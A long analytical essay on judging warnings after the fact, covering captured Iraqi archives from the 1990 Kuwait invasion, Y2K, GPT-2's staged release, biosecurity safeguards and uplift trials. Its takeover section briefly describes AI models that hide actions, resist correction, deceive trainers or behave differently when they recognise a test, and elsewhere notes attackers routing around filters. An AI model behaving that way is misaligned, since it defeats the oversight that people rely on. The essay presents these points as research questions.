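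Reed and Walberg argue that the United States and Taiwan have since warned too often. They say that if every Chinese flight near the island is treated as an emergency, Taiwan's public will not react to a real one, and note that polls consistently find Taiwanese people assessing the threat differently from Washington. The polls do not show that the warnings caused this difference, since people who have lived with a threat for decades may judge it differently anyway. Publishing claims that prove wrong would also make later accurate warnings harder to believe. According to Calabresi, the White House required high-confidence assessments for public release, but another official said of the disclosures about Russia that "it doesn't have to be solid intelligence".

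## What captured records and opened archives can prove

Some verdicts on the five crises are firmer than others, mainly because the adversaries' papers survive unevenly. Historians have the Politburo's minutes on Poland, but nobody has produced an Iraqi order from 1961 either to invade Kuwait or to hold back. An adversary's own papers are the most direct evidence of whether an attack was coming, but some kinds prove much more than others, and every archive has gaps.

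Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 after a few men had planned the attack in secret. American forces captured a large part of the Iraqi government's archive thirteen years later, so historians can check how much evidence that plan left behind. This helps them judge what it means when they search the files for another year and find no evidence of a plan.

### What each kind of paper can prove

The table ranks papers by how well they show that an attack was on its way, starting with the strongest.

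| Kind of paper | What it can prove | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A dated order to attack | Leaders had told units to attack at a set time | They may still have been ready to cancel it |
| A record of leaders' private discussions, made at the time | What they wanted, feared and considered | They may have kept the real decision for a smaller meeting |
| Logistics records, such as movement orders, fuel requests and target photographs | Units were really preparing | An exercise or a serious bluff needs many of the same things |
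| A contingency plan | Staff officers had worked out how to attack | Nobody may have intended to order it |
| Later memoirs and interviews | Conversations and motives that nobody wrote down | The authors know how events turned out and have reputations to protect |

The ranking would change for a different question. A recorded discussion is usually better than an order for finding out whether a foreign response changed a leader's mind, because orders seldom give reasons.

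Iraq's planning in the summer of 1990 shows why contingency plans rank low as evidence of intent. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023) describes a Plan A, to seize the islands of Warba and Bubiyan and a strip of land no more than 30–50 kilometres deep, and a Plan B, to seize the whole country. Plan A was more likely until late July. If Saddam had kept to it, the records would still have contained a detailed plan for a full conquest that he had decided against.

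Wafiq al-Samarrai, the Iraqi intelligence general who defected in 1994, described another such plan in FRONTLINE's *Interview with General Wafic Al Samarrai*. He said his colleagues had a detailed plan to take Saudi Arabia's oil wells, and Saddam would have gone on to eastern Saudi Arabia if nobody had punished him for Kuwait. Iraq never tried to, though it did raid the border town of al-Khafji in January 1991. The American troops who began landing in Saudi Arabia in August 1990 may have deterred an invasion, but the plan alone cannot show that Saddam would have ordered one.

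### How much trace the 1990 invasion left

Woods (2008) reconstructs the planning from the Iraqi side in *Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)*. The table combines that account with Chardell's and gives the evidence for each step.

| Date in 1990 | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From May | Military intelligence makes more studies of Kuwait and its terrain | The service's own documents |
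| Early summer | Saddam tells the Republican Guard's chief of staff to plan the seizure of Kuwait | A recording from November 1991 |
| 27 June | Saddam and his closest advisers discuss using force | Later books by Saad Bazzaz, one of them titled *The Generals Are the Last to Know* |
| 11 July | The air force photographs military targets in Kuwait City | The captured photograph |
| 12 July | Military intelligence starts supplying the Republican Guard with reports on Kuwait | An internal Iraqi summary from 2001 |
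| Mid-July | Advisers discuss seizing Kuwaiti oil wells by surprise | A recording made at the time |
| 20 July | A brigade commander swears to keep the invasion plan secret | His memoir |
| 31 July | Brigade commanders learn the date and hour | The same memoir |
| 1 August | Saddam and a few advisers take the final decision, just before midnight | Later accounts |

At most three of these nine steps are supported by evidence from before the invasion, and none of the three includes a decision to invade. The terrain studies and the photograph would fit a contingency plan just as well.

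The recording is more revealing, but also ambiguous. In the transcript that Woods and colleagues published, Saddam's advisers discuss a letter of complaint about Kuwait that Iraq was about to send to the Arab League. One, Muhammad, wants to seize the wells before the letter goes out, because he fears that other Arab states will put their armies in the way. The vice president objects that this would make Iraq look like the aggressor. Izzat Ibrahim, Saddam's deputy, likes the letter because it leaves room for a settlement. They reach no decision. If Kuwait had given in that month, historians might now read this recording as evidence of a show of force meant to coerce, as many read the October 1994 recording in which Saddam speaks of proceeding to a crisis.

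The record is thin largely because of secrecy. General Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, later said that the Republican Guard had carried out the invasion without his knowledge. The historian Amatzia Baram writes in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) that Saddam gave his leadership council four hours' notice. This is compatible with the mid-July recording, since men who had discussed using force may not have known that Saddam had chosen to use it.

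Ra'ad Hamdani, the brigade commander in the table, led the unit that was to spearhead the invasion. When his brigade moved south on 15 July, he told his officers that it was probably a show of force to pressure Kuwait. He believed this himself until 20 July, when his commander made him swear an oath beside a Koran. An officer who left the brigade between those dates could have sincerely testified that the deployment was a bluff.

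Iraq's invasion of Kuwait shows that even a dated order may be conditional. Hamdani learned on 31 July that the attack would begin at four in the morning on 2 August. At that point, Iraqi and Kuwaiti negotiators had not finished their talks in the Saudi city of Jeddah. By Chardell's account, Saddam made the final decision at a late meeting, after his delegation came home empty-handed on the evening of 1 August. That meeting may only have confirmed what he had already decided. But if Kuwait had conceded enough in Jeddah, the archive might hold a genuine, dated order for an attack that never took place, even though nobody had deterred it.

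Some people date the decision much earlier. Iraqi exiles said Saddam had begun planning in March, but Chardell has seen no evidence for this. Samarrai thought Saddam had decided in April, citing a speech of 2 April in which he threatened to burn half of Israel. Chardell argues from Iraqi, British and American records that Saddam made this threat because he feared an Israeli air strike. The documentary evidence begins in May and is mostly from July. An American intelligence officer cited by Woods said the first military signs of a move towards Kuwait appeared about twelve days before the attack.

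The 1990 case also makes the archive look more complete than it would be for an attack that never came. Because the invasion happened, Republican Guard officers held a seminar on it in about 1993, Saddam reminisced about it on tape, and generals wrote memoirs about it. If Saddam had called it off at midnight on 1 August, historians would probably have little beyond the three ambiguous items from before the invasion and some orders to move troops. If he had considered an attack and dropped the idea in June, there might be no record of it.

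### What silence in the files is worth

Researchers may search captured records and opened archives for signs of a planned attack and find none. How far this should lower their estimate of the chance that an attack was planned depends on how often they would find nothing even if there had been a plan.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a historian thinks before opening the files that there is a 40 per cent chance that an adversary planned an attack. Because planners are secretive and archives are incomplete, the historian expects to find no evidence of a plan half the time even if there was one. If there was no plan, the historian expects to find no evidence 95 per cent of the time. The other 5 per cent allows for a misleading paper, such as a contingency plan that could be mistaken for a plan to attack.

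Now imagine 100 such crises. The adversary had a plan in 40 of them, and 20 of those leave silent files. In the other 60 there was no plan, and 57 leave silent files. That makes 77 cases of silence, of which 20 hide a real plan:

P(plan, given silence) = (0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.20 / 0.77 ≈ 0.26

Finding no record of a plan lowers the probability that there was one from 40 to about 26 per cent.

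The result depends heavily on how often a historian would miss a real plan. If the planners put so little on paper that the historian would miss it 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of a plan only from 40 to about 39 per cent. If the government wrote nearly everything down and the archive survived almost whole, so that the historian would miss a real plan only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 7 per cent. Finding a suspicious paper changes the probability more than finding nothing does. With the original figures, it raises the probability from 40 to about 87 per cent, because 20 of the 23 cases that produce such a paper involve a real plan.

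The 1990 evidence suggests that if Saddam had privately considered an attack and dropped it, the chance that his government's records would show no trace of it should be well above 50 per cent. The chance should be much lower for an attack that had reached the stage of moving divisions, because so many people have to write orders and requisition fuel. A lack of records is therefore better evidence that no divisions moved than that Saddam never considered an attack.

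Woods and colleagues warn that absence of evidence is not necessarily evidence of absence. The calculation makes this warning more exact. Finding nothing is always some evidence against a plan if a plan would have made a discovery more likely, but that evidence may be very weak. If nobody has looked, it is no evidence at all. Almost nobody has looked for evidence from 1961, so the lack of a known Iraqi order should hardly change anyone's estimate of what Qasim intended.

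### The captured Iraqi collection

American troops collected the Iraqi records in 2003 from government buildings in and around Baghdad. They found some files in their original places, others in heaps awaiting destruction, and bags of documents buried in a garden. Woods and colleagues found no Iraqi catalogue of the recordings, so they cannot tell what share has survived. In 2006 the US government posted about 11,000 of the captured records online, then took them down that November over concerns that some contained nuclear research data.

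The Defense Department opened the collection to scholars in 2010 through the Conflict Records Research Center, at the National Defense University in Washington. The centre held digital copies, and its staff translated and transcribed about 200 of the thousands of hours of the regime's recorded conversations. It closed in 2015 for budgetary reasons.

According to a Freedom of Information Act request by Steve Coll, a journalist and the dean of Columbia Journalism School (2019), the Defense Department then tried to transfer the records to a university, could not decide how, and moved them to one of its own offices, where researchers could not use them. A website still offered 28 transcripts of conversations involving Saddam. Coll asked for more than 130 recordings and documents. In 2023 Chardell described the centre as defunct and thanked another scholar, Michael Brill, for giving him access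 to its materials after it closed. Readers without such a contact have had to rely largely on published excerpts, the website and other collections, such as the Hoover Institution's set of nearly three million pages from Saddam's Baath Party.

A published selection contains only a small part of the whole archive, so a plan's absence from it is weaker evidence that no plan existed. For their 2010 volume, Woods and colleagues began with summaries of more than 7,000 audio files. They narrowed these to about 2,300 in which Saddam had a significant part, then to about 900 on national security, and printed excerpts from 87. If a researcher finds no mention of a plan in a random tenth of the relevant files, the probability of a plan in the earlier example falls only from 40 to about 39 per cent.

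A record on Coll's list illustrates the problem. It covers a meeting on 1 July 1990, four days after Saddam reportedly discussed using force against Kuwait with his closest advisers. According to the catalogue, he talked there about marriage, women's liberation and other topics.

### How a genuine archive can mislead

Governments choose what to release. After invading Kuwait, Iraq published its transcript of Saddam's meeting with the American ambassador, April Glaspie, to blame her for not warning him clearly. It also said it had a recording of the Saudi king conspiring to keep oil prices low, which Chardell thinks Iraq may have fabricated. When Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, the regime released a recording in which he seemed to call for an invasion of Kuwait, and he replied that Iraqi television had doctored it. Woods and colleagues regard material the regime meant for the public as the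 least trustworthy, but they think the captured collection contains very little of it.

Authentic, secret internal reports can also be false. Woods found that the regime's incentives led to "carefully documented falsehoods" in very detailed correspondence. Officials kept elaborate files to protect themselves against charges of disloyalty, and advisers held back bad news.

Translation adds more doubt. On 17 July 1990 Saddam used an Arabic idiom in a speech about Kuwait's oil policy. Chardell takes it to mean roughly that it is better to cut one's own neck than to lose one's livelihood. The New York Times rendered it as "cutting necks is better than cutting means of living", which sounds like a threat to somebody else. Glaspie's version was "We prefer death to humiliation". Any Arabic speaker could check this public sentence, but most of the private recordings reached Chardell without the Arabic,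 so he could not check their translations. The text of the invasion order that Woods quotes gives the day as Monday 2 August, but that date was a Thursday, so the text may be a later recollection or a faulty translation.

Gaps in an archive are seldom random. Woods and colleagues think that Saddam discussed some of the most sensitive matters only one-to-one. Just before the 2003 war, the regime reportedly ordered the destruction of its files on ethnic cleansing in the Kurdish north. Recordings are most plentiful between 1983 and 1996 and become scarcer afterwards. Saddam suspected UN inspectors of planting microphones in his palaces and increasingly met his advisers outdoors.

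Witnesses fill some of the gaps but have interests of their own. In the FRONTLINE interview, Samarrai calls his service's intelligence reports "perfect". He also says that only a very select few knew Saddam's plans, and then that those plans were well known to intelligence officers like him. The Iraqi summary from 2001 also presents military intelligence favourably, stating that the service reported on 25 July 1990 that the United States had declared it would help Kuwait. This may be true, but a service's own account, written eleven years later, is not reliable evidence that it was right. Such a report is also somewhat at odds with what Woods told the Washington Institute, that Saddam wanted only raw information from his intelligence services and not analysis.

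In 1996, the year he fled Iraq, Khazraji said he had been kept in the dark about the invasion, when he had good reason to distance himself from it. Hamdani's description of the secrecy makes Khazraji's account more believable, but Hamdani's own memoir presents him as a reluctant invader who forbade his tanks to use armour-piercing shells. Historians can at least check how Hamdani's story developed, because an earlier version is in the Hoover Institution's *Kevin M. Woods Iraqi Monographs* and he published an expanded one in Beirut in 2006. He is easier to believe where he admits something embarrassing, such as having misjudged the purpose of his brigade's deployment.

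### Which cases new papers could settle

The Kuwait crisis of October 1994 is the best candidate, because the United States may already hold much of the evidence and recordings from that period are plentiful. Coll's list includes a meeting on 3 September 1994 at which Saddam and his political advisers discussed oil, deserters and a dispute with Saudi Arabia. It also includes several meetings that the cataloguers could date only roughly to that year. One of these may be an earlier meeting that Saddam mentioned to his colleagues in October. If so, its record could show whether they had discussed seizing territory or only creating a crisis. A withdrawal order marked with the time would show whether Saddam gave it before or after CNN reported that American ground troops were coming.

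The captured collection is unlikely to help with 1961, because it consists mainly of records from Saddam's government and the recordings begin in late 1976. Qasim may never have written down an order. But a regimental diary or railway log from June 1961, if one survived the coups of 1963 and 1968, would show whether the missing tanks left Baghdad and whether they turned back after the British landed.

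Egyptian papers would be the most useful evidence on Israel's alert in the spring of 1973. An attack order for May, or Sadat's correspondence with Assad about a delay, could show whether Sadat postponed a real attack, as Rabinovich thinks, or whether none was imminent, as Gelber thinks. Less is missing on Poland, where Soviet minutes already explain most of what Moscow did. The main gap is a record of what the leaders said about Carter's message between its arrival and the summit on 5 December 1980. To test the claim that publicity delayed the invasion of Ukraine by a week, historians would need a dated series of Russian orders, which the present government in Moscow has no obvious reason to release.

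If Qasim in 1961 or Saddam in 1994 was waiting to see whether anyone would defend Kuwait before deciding whether to invade, he never had to make that decision once foreign troops arrived, so no archive can contain it. The closest substitute would be an instruction telling his commanders what to do if nobody defended Kuwait.

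## Warnings about AI that led to safeguards

Historians cannot rerun the summer of 1961 without the British landing in Kuwait, but engineers can sometimes run a machine without a precaution and see what happens. They did so before 2000, when many people expected computers around the world to fail at midnight on 1 January. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed.

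### The Year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. The fault could affect anything that compared dates, from payrolls and card readers to the chips that control lifts and production lines. Newspapers in the 1990s warned of power cuts and lost bank records. Engineers could rewrite every date with four digits. A cheaper repair kept two-digit years and added a rule, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, but this only postponed the fault.

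Nobody knows exactly what the Y2K work cost. According to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the United States spent about $100 billion. The usual worldwide figure of $500 billion came from a Newsweek journalist, and a market research firm put the worldwide total at $320 billion. The committee judged the American effort justified.

Some computers failed anyway. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists fifteen nuclear reactors that shut down and a pumping station whose failure cut off oil to Istanbul. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty repair. In Britain, a computer system in nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong screening results for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told they needed no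 further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

The Senate committee knew of hundreds of faults but no serious disruption. It thought the full extent of the faults would never be known, because companies had no incentive to report problems they could fix themselves.

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had expected little trouble, pointed to the places that had prepared least. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany, yet neither country had noticeable trouble. Small firms and schools that had done nothing also reopened in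 January with few problems.

People could have used Quiggin's second argument before 2000. Consultants expected 35 per cent of the failures to come during 1999, as computers began handling dates in the following year. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so there was little reason to expect a catastrophe in 2000. He thought most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke.

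Italy was only partly unprepared, so it is an imperfect control group. Thomas quotes figures for 1999 that put spending at $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States, with telephone lines serving as a rough measure of how computerised a country was. Italian companies also bought products that their makers had already repaired for all customers, and late starters could use automatic tools that cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents.

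Quiggin replied that if it was so easy to borrow other people's work, Australia should have started late too. This is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but it implies that somebody had to do the work. Thomas is not neutral either, having led Deloitte's international consulting on the problem.

The best evidence comes from engineers who moved clocks forward, because such tests show the failures that would have happened without repairs. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. A Swedish nuclear plant did the same in 1998, and its computers failed to recognise the date and shut down the reactor. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and about three of those would have failed.

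Many warnings about particular machines were therefore self-negating. The prediction of general collapse was a false alarm, and people could have known this before midnight. According to the Senate committee, testing suggested late in 1999 that 0.001 per cent of embedded chips would fail, compared with earlier projections of 2–3 per cent. Waiting for failures would have been good enough for a time clock, but not for the hospital screening system, which kept producing plausible wrong answers.

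Twenty-five years after the date rollover, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that he still regretted the lack of any serious evaluation. Australia had spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its official account ran to 17 pages. He agreed with his critics that some critical systems had needed repair. One critic, a software engineer, replied that he had found faults that would have affected laboratories serving millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin recalled sitting on the board of an organisation with no date-critical systems and hearing that it should check the microwave ovens.

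### GPT-2, withheld and then released

AI companies can also run the same product with and without its protections, but the harms they warn about depend on what people choose to do with the product. A filter that blocks an attacker's requests for help reduces the danger even if it does not deter him.

In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a program trained to write text by predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, and mass-produced spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine what a model writes), and published a version less than a tenth of that size.

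OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. It reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Its partners at Cornell University surveyed people, who gave the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version. Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

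Staged release works as a test because a developer can watch how people use a weak version before publishing a stronger one. The test is slow, and the tools for detecting misuse are poor. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company thought it too unreliable to use alone, so some misuse could easily have gone unnoticed.

Withholding the full GPT-2 model did not stop others from building their own copies. In August OpenAI said that it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. None had published a model of the full size, and two research teams with similar systems had openly adopted the same staged approach. The lack of visible misuse in 2019 may therefore be partly due to restraint by several organisations. But the full model was barely more convincing than the smaller one anybody could already download, so the warning about GPT-2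 itself was probably a false alarm. OpenAI had also predicted that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable, a forecast that GPT-2's record cannot test.

### Precautions against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, because it feared the model might help people with only basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It added filters that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information, and it offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them. To prevent theft of the model, it put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its computers. These limits make a large model slow to copy, which gives staff a chance to notice.

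Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter protections. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but it could no longer confidently rule out the danger for Opus 4.

Two months later OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run programs for the user. The company treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review. An OpenAI employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them.

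No publicly known biological attack was carried out with help from either model. This is very weak evidence about whether the safeguards work, because such attacks are rare anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that the unprotected models would lead to one attack in a hundred years, and that working safeguards would cut this to one in a thousand years. Ten years without an attack would then be 99 per cent likely if the safeguards worked and 90 per cent likely if they did nothing. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely would put the chance that the safeguards worked at only 52 per cent after those ten years.

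### Trials with novices

Better evidence comes from experiments that measure "uplift", the difference in how well people do parts of the dangerous task, or a harmless version of it, with and without a model's help. In Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used the internet alone, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave the plans written with Claude Opus 4 much higher marks and found far fewer critical mistakes in them.

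Someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn this into laboratory work. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot had only eight participants and found no uplift, although both groups did surprisingly well.

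Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, a list of objectives, a fully equipped laboratory and thirty-nine four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the internet but not AI. The other half could use both the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

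Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the core sequence of three tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models were least useful for the task that required choosing specific DNA fragments, because they often invented wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

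So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical one by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, or from a somewhat lower chance of success to more than double.

AI's help is easier to see in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate" than people with only the internet. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold.

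The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, so it tested almost exactly the generation of models for which the two companies had adopted safeguards. On this evidence, the filters probably prevented little that summer, at least among complete beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. It also cites work in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and Anthropic said one reason for acting early was that it could refine its protections before it needed them.

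Even a clear laboratory result would be weak evidence of the number of attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Most novices have no wish to start an outbreak, and an attacker needs money, materials and persistence as well as skill.

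### What trials leave out

The trials compare an unprotected model with the internet, so a company can use them to estimate how much harm it might be preventing, but not how much its safeguards actually prevent. Measuring that would require a third group that tried to get around the protected model's filters. Anthropic tested the filters separately and found that they made such attempts much less successful, but no published trial has compared all three groups on the same task.

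Companies can also count the requests their filters block. A raw count proves little, because a student studying for an exam may ask the same question as a would-be poisoner. Anthropic accepts that its filters sometimes stop legitimate users. A blocked request is stronger evidence of harmful intent if the same person repeatedly rewords the question, moves on to the next step in the process and asks where to buy the ingredients.

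Someone refused by one company's model may use another's. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter most here because their makers cannot monitor or withdraw them after release. They also provide a rough comparison group. If people use unprotected open models for years without causing the predicted harm, filters on equally capable closed models are probably preventing little of it.

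The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the company Reflection, describes a trial run before release to measure how much danger the company's new model, Beam, would add to what was already available. Novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot, without knowing which they had. The trial covered only one virus and was too small to give a statistically significant answer. The method also has a weakness that grows with time, because the total danger can rise a long way even if each developer shows that its model is hardly more dangerous than the last one.

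### Safeguards adopted in 2026

In October Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports the effect on a hacking test. On 9 November Anthropic released a single underlying model in two versions with different levels of protection (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on general releases in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

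| Step | Harm it was meant to prevent | Observed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot left cyberattack material out of training | Attackers using the model to break into computers | The model scored 81 per cent on the hacking test instead of 90.5, while its predecessor had scored 33 |
| Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Less than a month of use, too short to judge |
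| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Misuse that the present filters would let through | Nothing yet, since the pause is days old |

Moonshot is one of the few developers to have published an estimate of how its model would have performed without a safeguard. Leaving out the material doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor, presumably because skill at hacking comes largely from skill at programming. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so someone with the missing material could try to train the model on it, much as the Middlebury researchers had adapted GPT-2.

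Anthropic's two versions could provide an even cleaner comparison because they share the same underlying model. Its staff could give both versions the same tasks and see which tasks the safeguards stop. The users are harder to compare because Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos. If few attacks came from Mythos accounts, that would show that Anthropic chose well, but it would be weak evidence of what the public would do with the same access.

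The release pause will be the hardest of the three to assess. If Anthropic improves its filters and then releases the model without trouble, outsiders will not know whether the older filters would have been enough. Anthropic could find out by running both sets of filters against the same recorded attacks.

### Hacking, a harm that has partly arrived

People had warned for years that AI would help criminals break into computers, and developers had added safeguards partly for that reason. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The centre said that the attacks used no new methods, but that AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

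This partly vindicates the warning. It also lets investigators examine which tools real attackers chose, which they could not do in a year without attacks. According to the centre, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Both routes avoid or weaken a company's checks on its customers, as one would expect if the checks were an obstacle.

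Price could explain the same pattern, since criminals also prefer cheap software. And if a blocked attacker does equally well with an open model, the safeguard protects one company's reputation but doesn't prevent the attack. Investigators could distinguish these explanations by recording which model each attacker used, how capable it was and whether the attacker had tried another one first. If an attacker fell back on a weaker model and failed, that would be good evidence that a safeguard had worked.

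The rise began before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that model cannot have started it. Both of Anthropic's November steps also came after the rise had begun, so the fact that they didn't prevent it does not show that they were ineffective. By then, the warning Anthropic was responding to partly described something already happening.

### Takeover warnings

Some researchers warn that AI systems might seize control from people. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people.

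Nobody can test this prediction by taking the safeguards away. Chrysler could set its clocks back after its Y2K experiment, but a developer that removed the safeguards from a model capable of taking over might not be able to undo a takeover. There would also be no unprepared country to use as a comparison, as Italy was for Y2K, because a takeover would affect prepared and unprepared countries alike.

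Researchers can put a model in a simulated situation and watch whether it disobeys, hides what it is doing or resists correction. Bad behaviour in these tests is a useful indicator, but good behaviour is weaker evidence because a capable model may recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere. Egypt's annual exercises similarly led Israeli analysts to expect that troops near the canal would go home. Small incidents in real use also help, but a model that breaks a rule to finish its task is not necessarily trying to seize power.

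The responses are equally hard to judge. Amodei's November announcement included a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). He said no incident had prompted it. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (December 2026) modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, the delay itself could do little to explain an uneventful 2029, though the work done during it might still matter.

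If three years passed without a takeover, Christiano would not have been simply wrong, because he gave a risk rather than a certainty, and it would still be unclear whether precautions had helped. Anyone whose warning fails can say that it was only a risk or that precautions worked, so these explanations need evidence beyond the absence of the predicted event. For example, researchers might find that an old model had learned to deceive its trainers, identify the change in training that removed the behaviour, and reproduce both results. That would show that one precaution had removed one dangerous tendency, but not that the tendency would have led to a takeover.

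### The charge of hype

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies warn about their products to advertise them. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) recorded a largely negative reaction from academic language researchers within a day of the GPT-2 announcement. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage. EFF, a digital rights group, thought the debate worth having but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted a staged release for a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

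OpenAI had said at the start that it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. Jack Clark, its policy director, answered the doubts by saying that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. This is a reasonable defence of a rehearsal, but it does not answer Etzioni, because a rehearsal does not need publicity, and the publicity left many people believing that the company had predicted a disaster that never came.

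Quiggin's account of the Year 2000 problem suggests that fear of blame, and not only advertising, can inflate a warning without anyone lying. An official who recommended doing little risked blame for any failure, while one who recommended checking everything risked nothing, because he could credit the checks if nothing went wrong. Thomas, who defends the repairs, accepts that suppliers exaggerated the threat to sell equipment and that others did so to get people's attention. AI companies face similar incentives, and a cautious or publicity-minded company could say "we cannot rule it out" about almost anything.

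Several facts count against the charge as it applies to 2025. Anthropic ruled out the danger for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so a model could be cleared under its standard. The consultants of the 1990s sold their remedies to other people, whereas AI companies pay for their own filters, which use extra computing power and sometimes annoy legitimate customers. Both companies also admitted that they lacked proof. Anthropic published a pilot study that found no uplift and was helping to fund a larger laboratory trial before its results could be known.

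The motives behind a warning cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, just as Britain's interest in oil did not settle what Qasim intended. Quiggin's proposal, an evaluation after the event, would do more to answer the sceptics. If Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their 2025 models, they could give them to new volunteers, with the filters on for one group and off for another, and publish how much difference the filters made.

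## Why heeded warnings are counted as false alarms

In four of the five crises, the attack that officials had warned of never came. On a simple list of warnings and outcomes, the warnings about both Kuwait crises, Israel and Poland would be false alarms, and the warning about Ukraine would be a success. Asking the three questions of each crisis gives a less clear-cut result.

### The five crises side by side

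| Crisis | Was an attack on its way? | Did the adversary learn of the response in time? | Did the response change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 1961 | Probably not, though Qasim may have been waiting to see whether anyone would defend Kuwait (weak evidence) | Yes, by 1 July (strong evidence) | Unknown (almost no evidence) |
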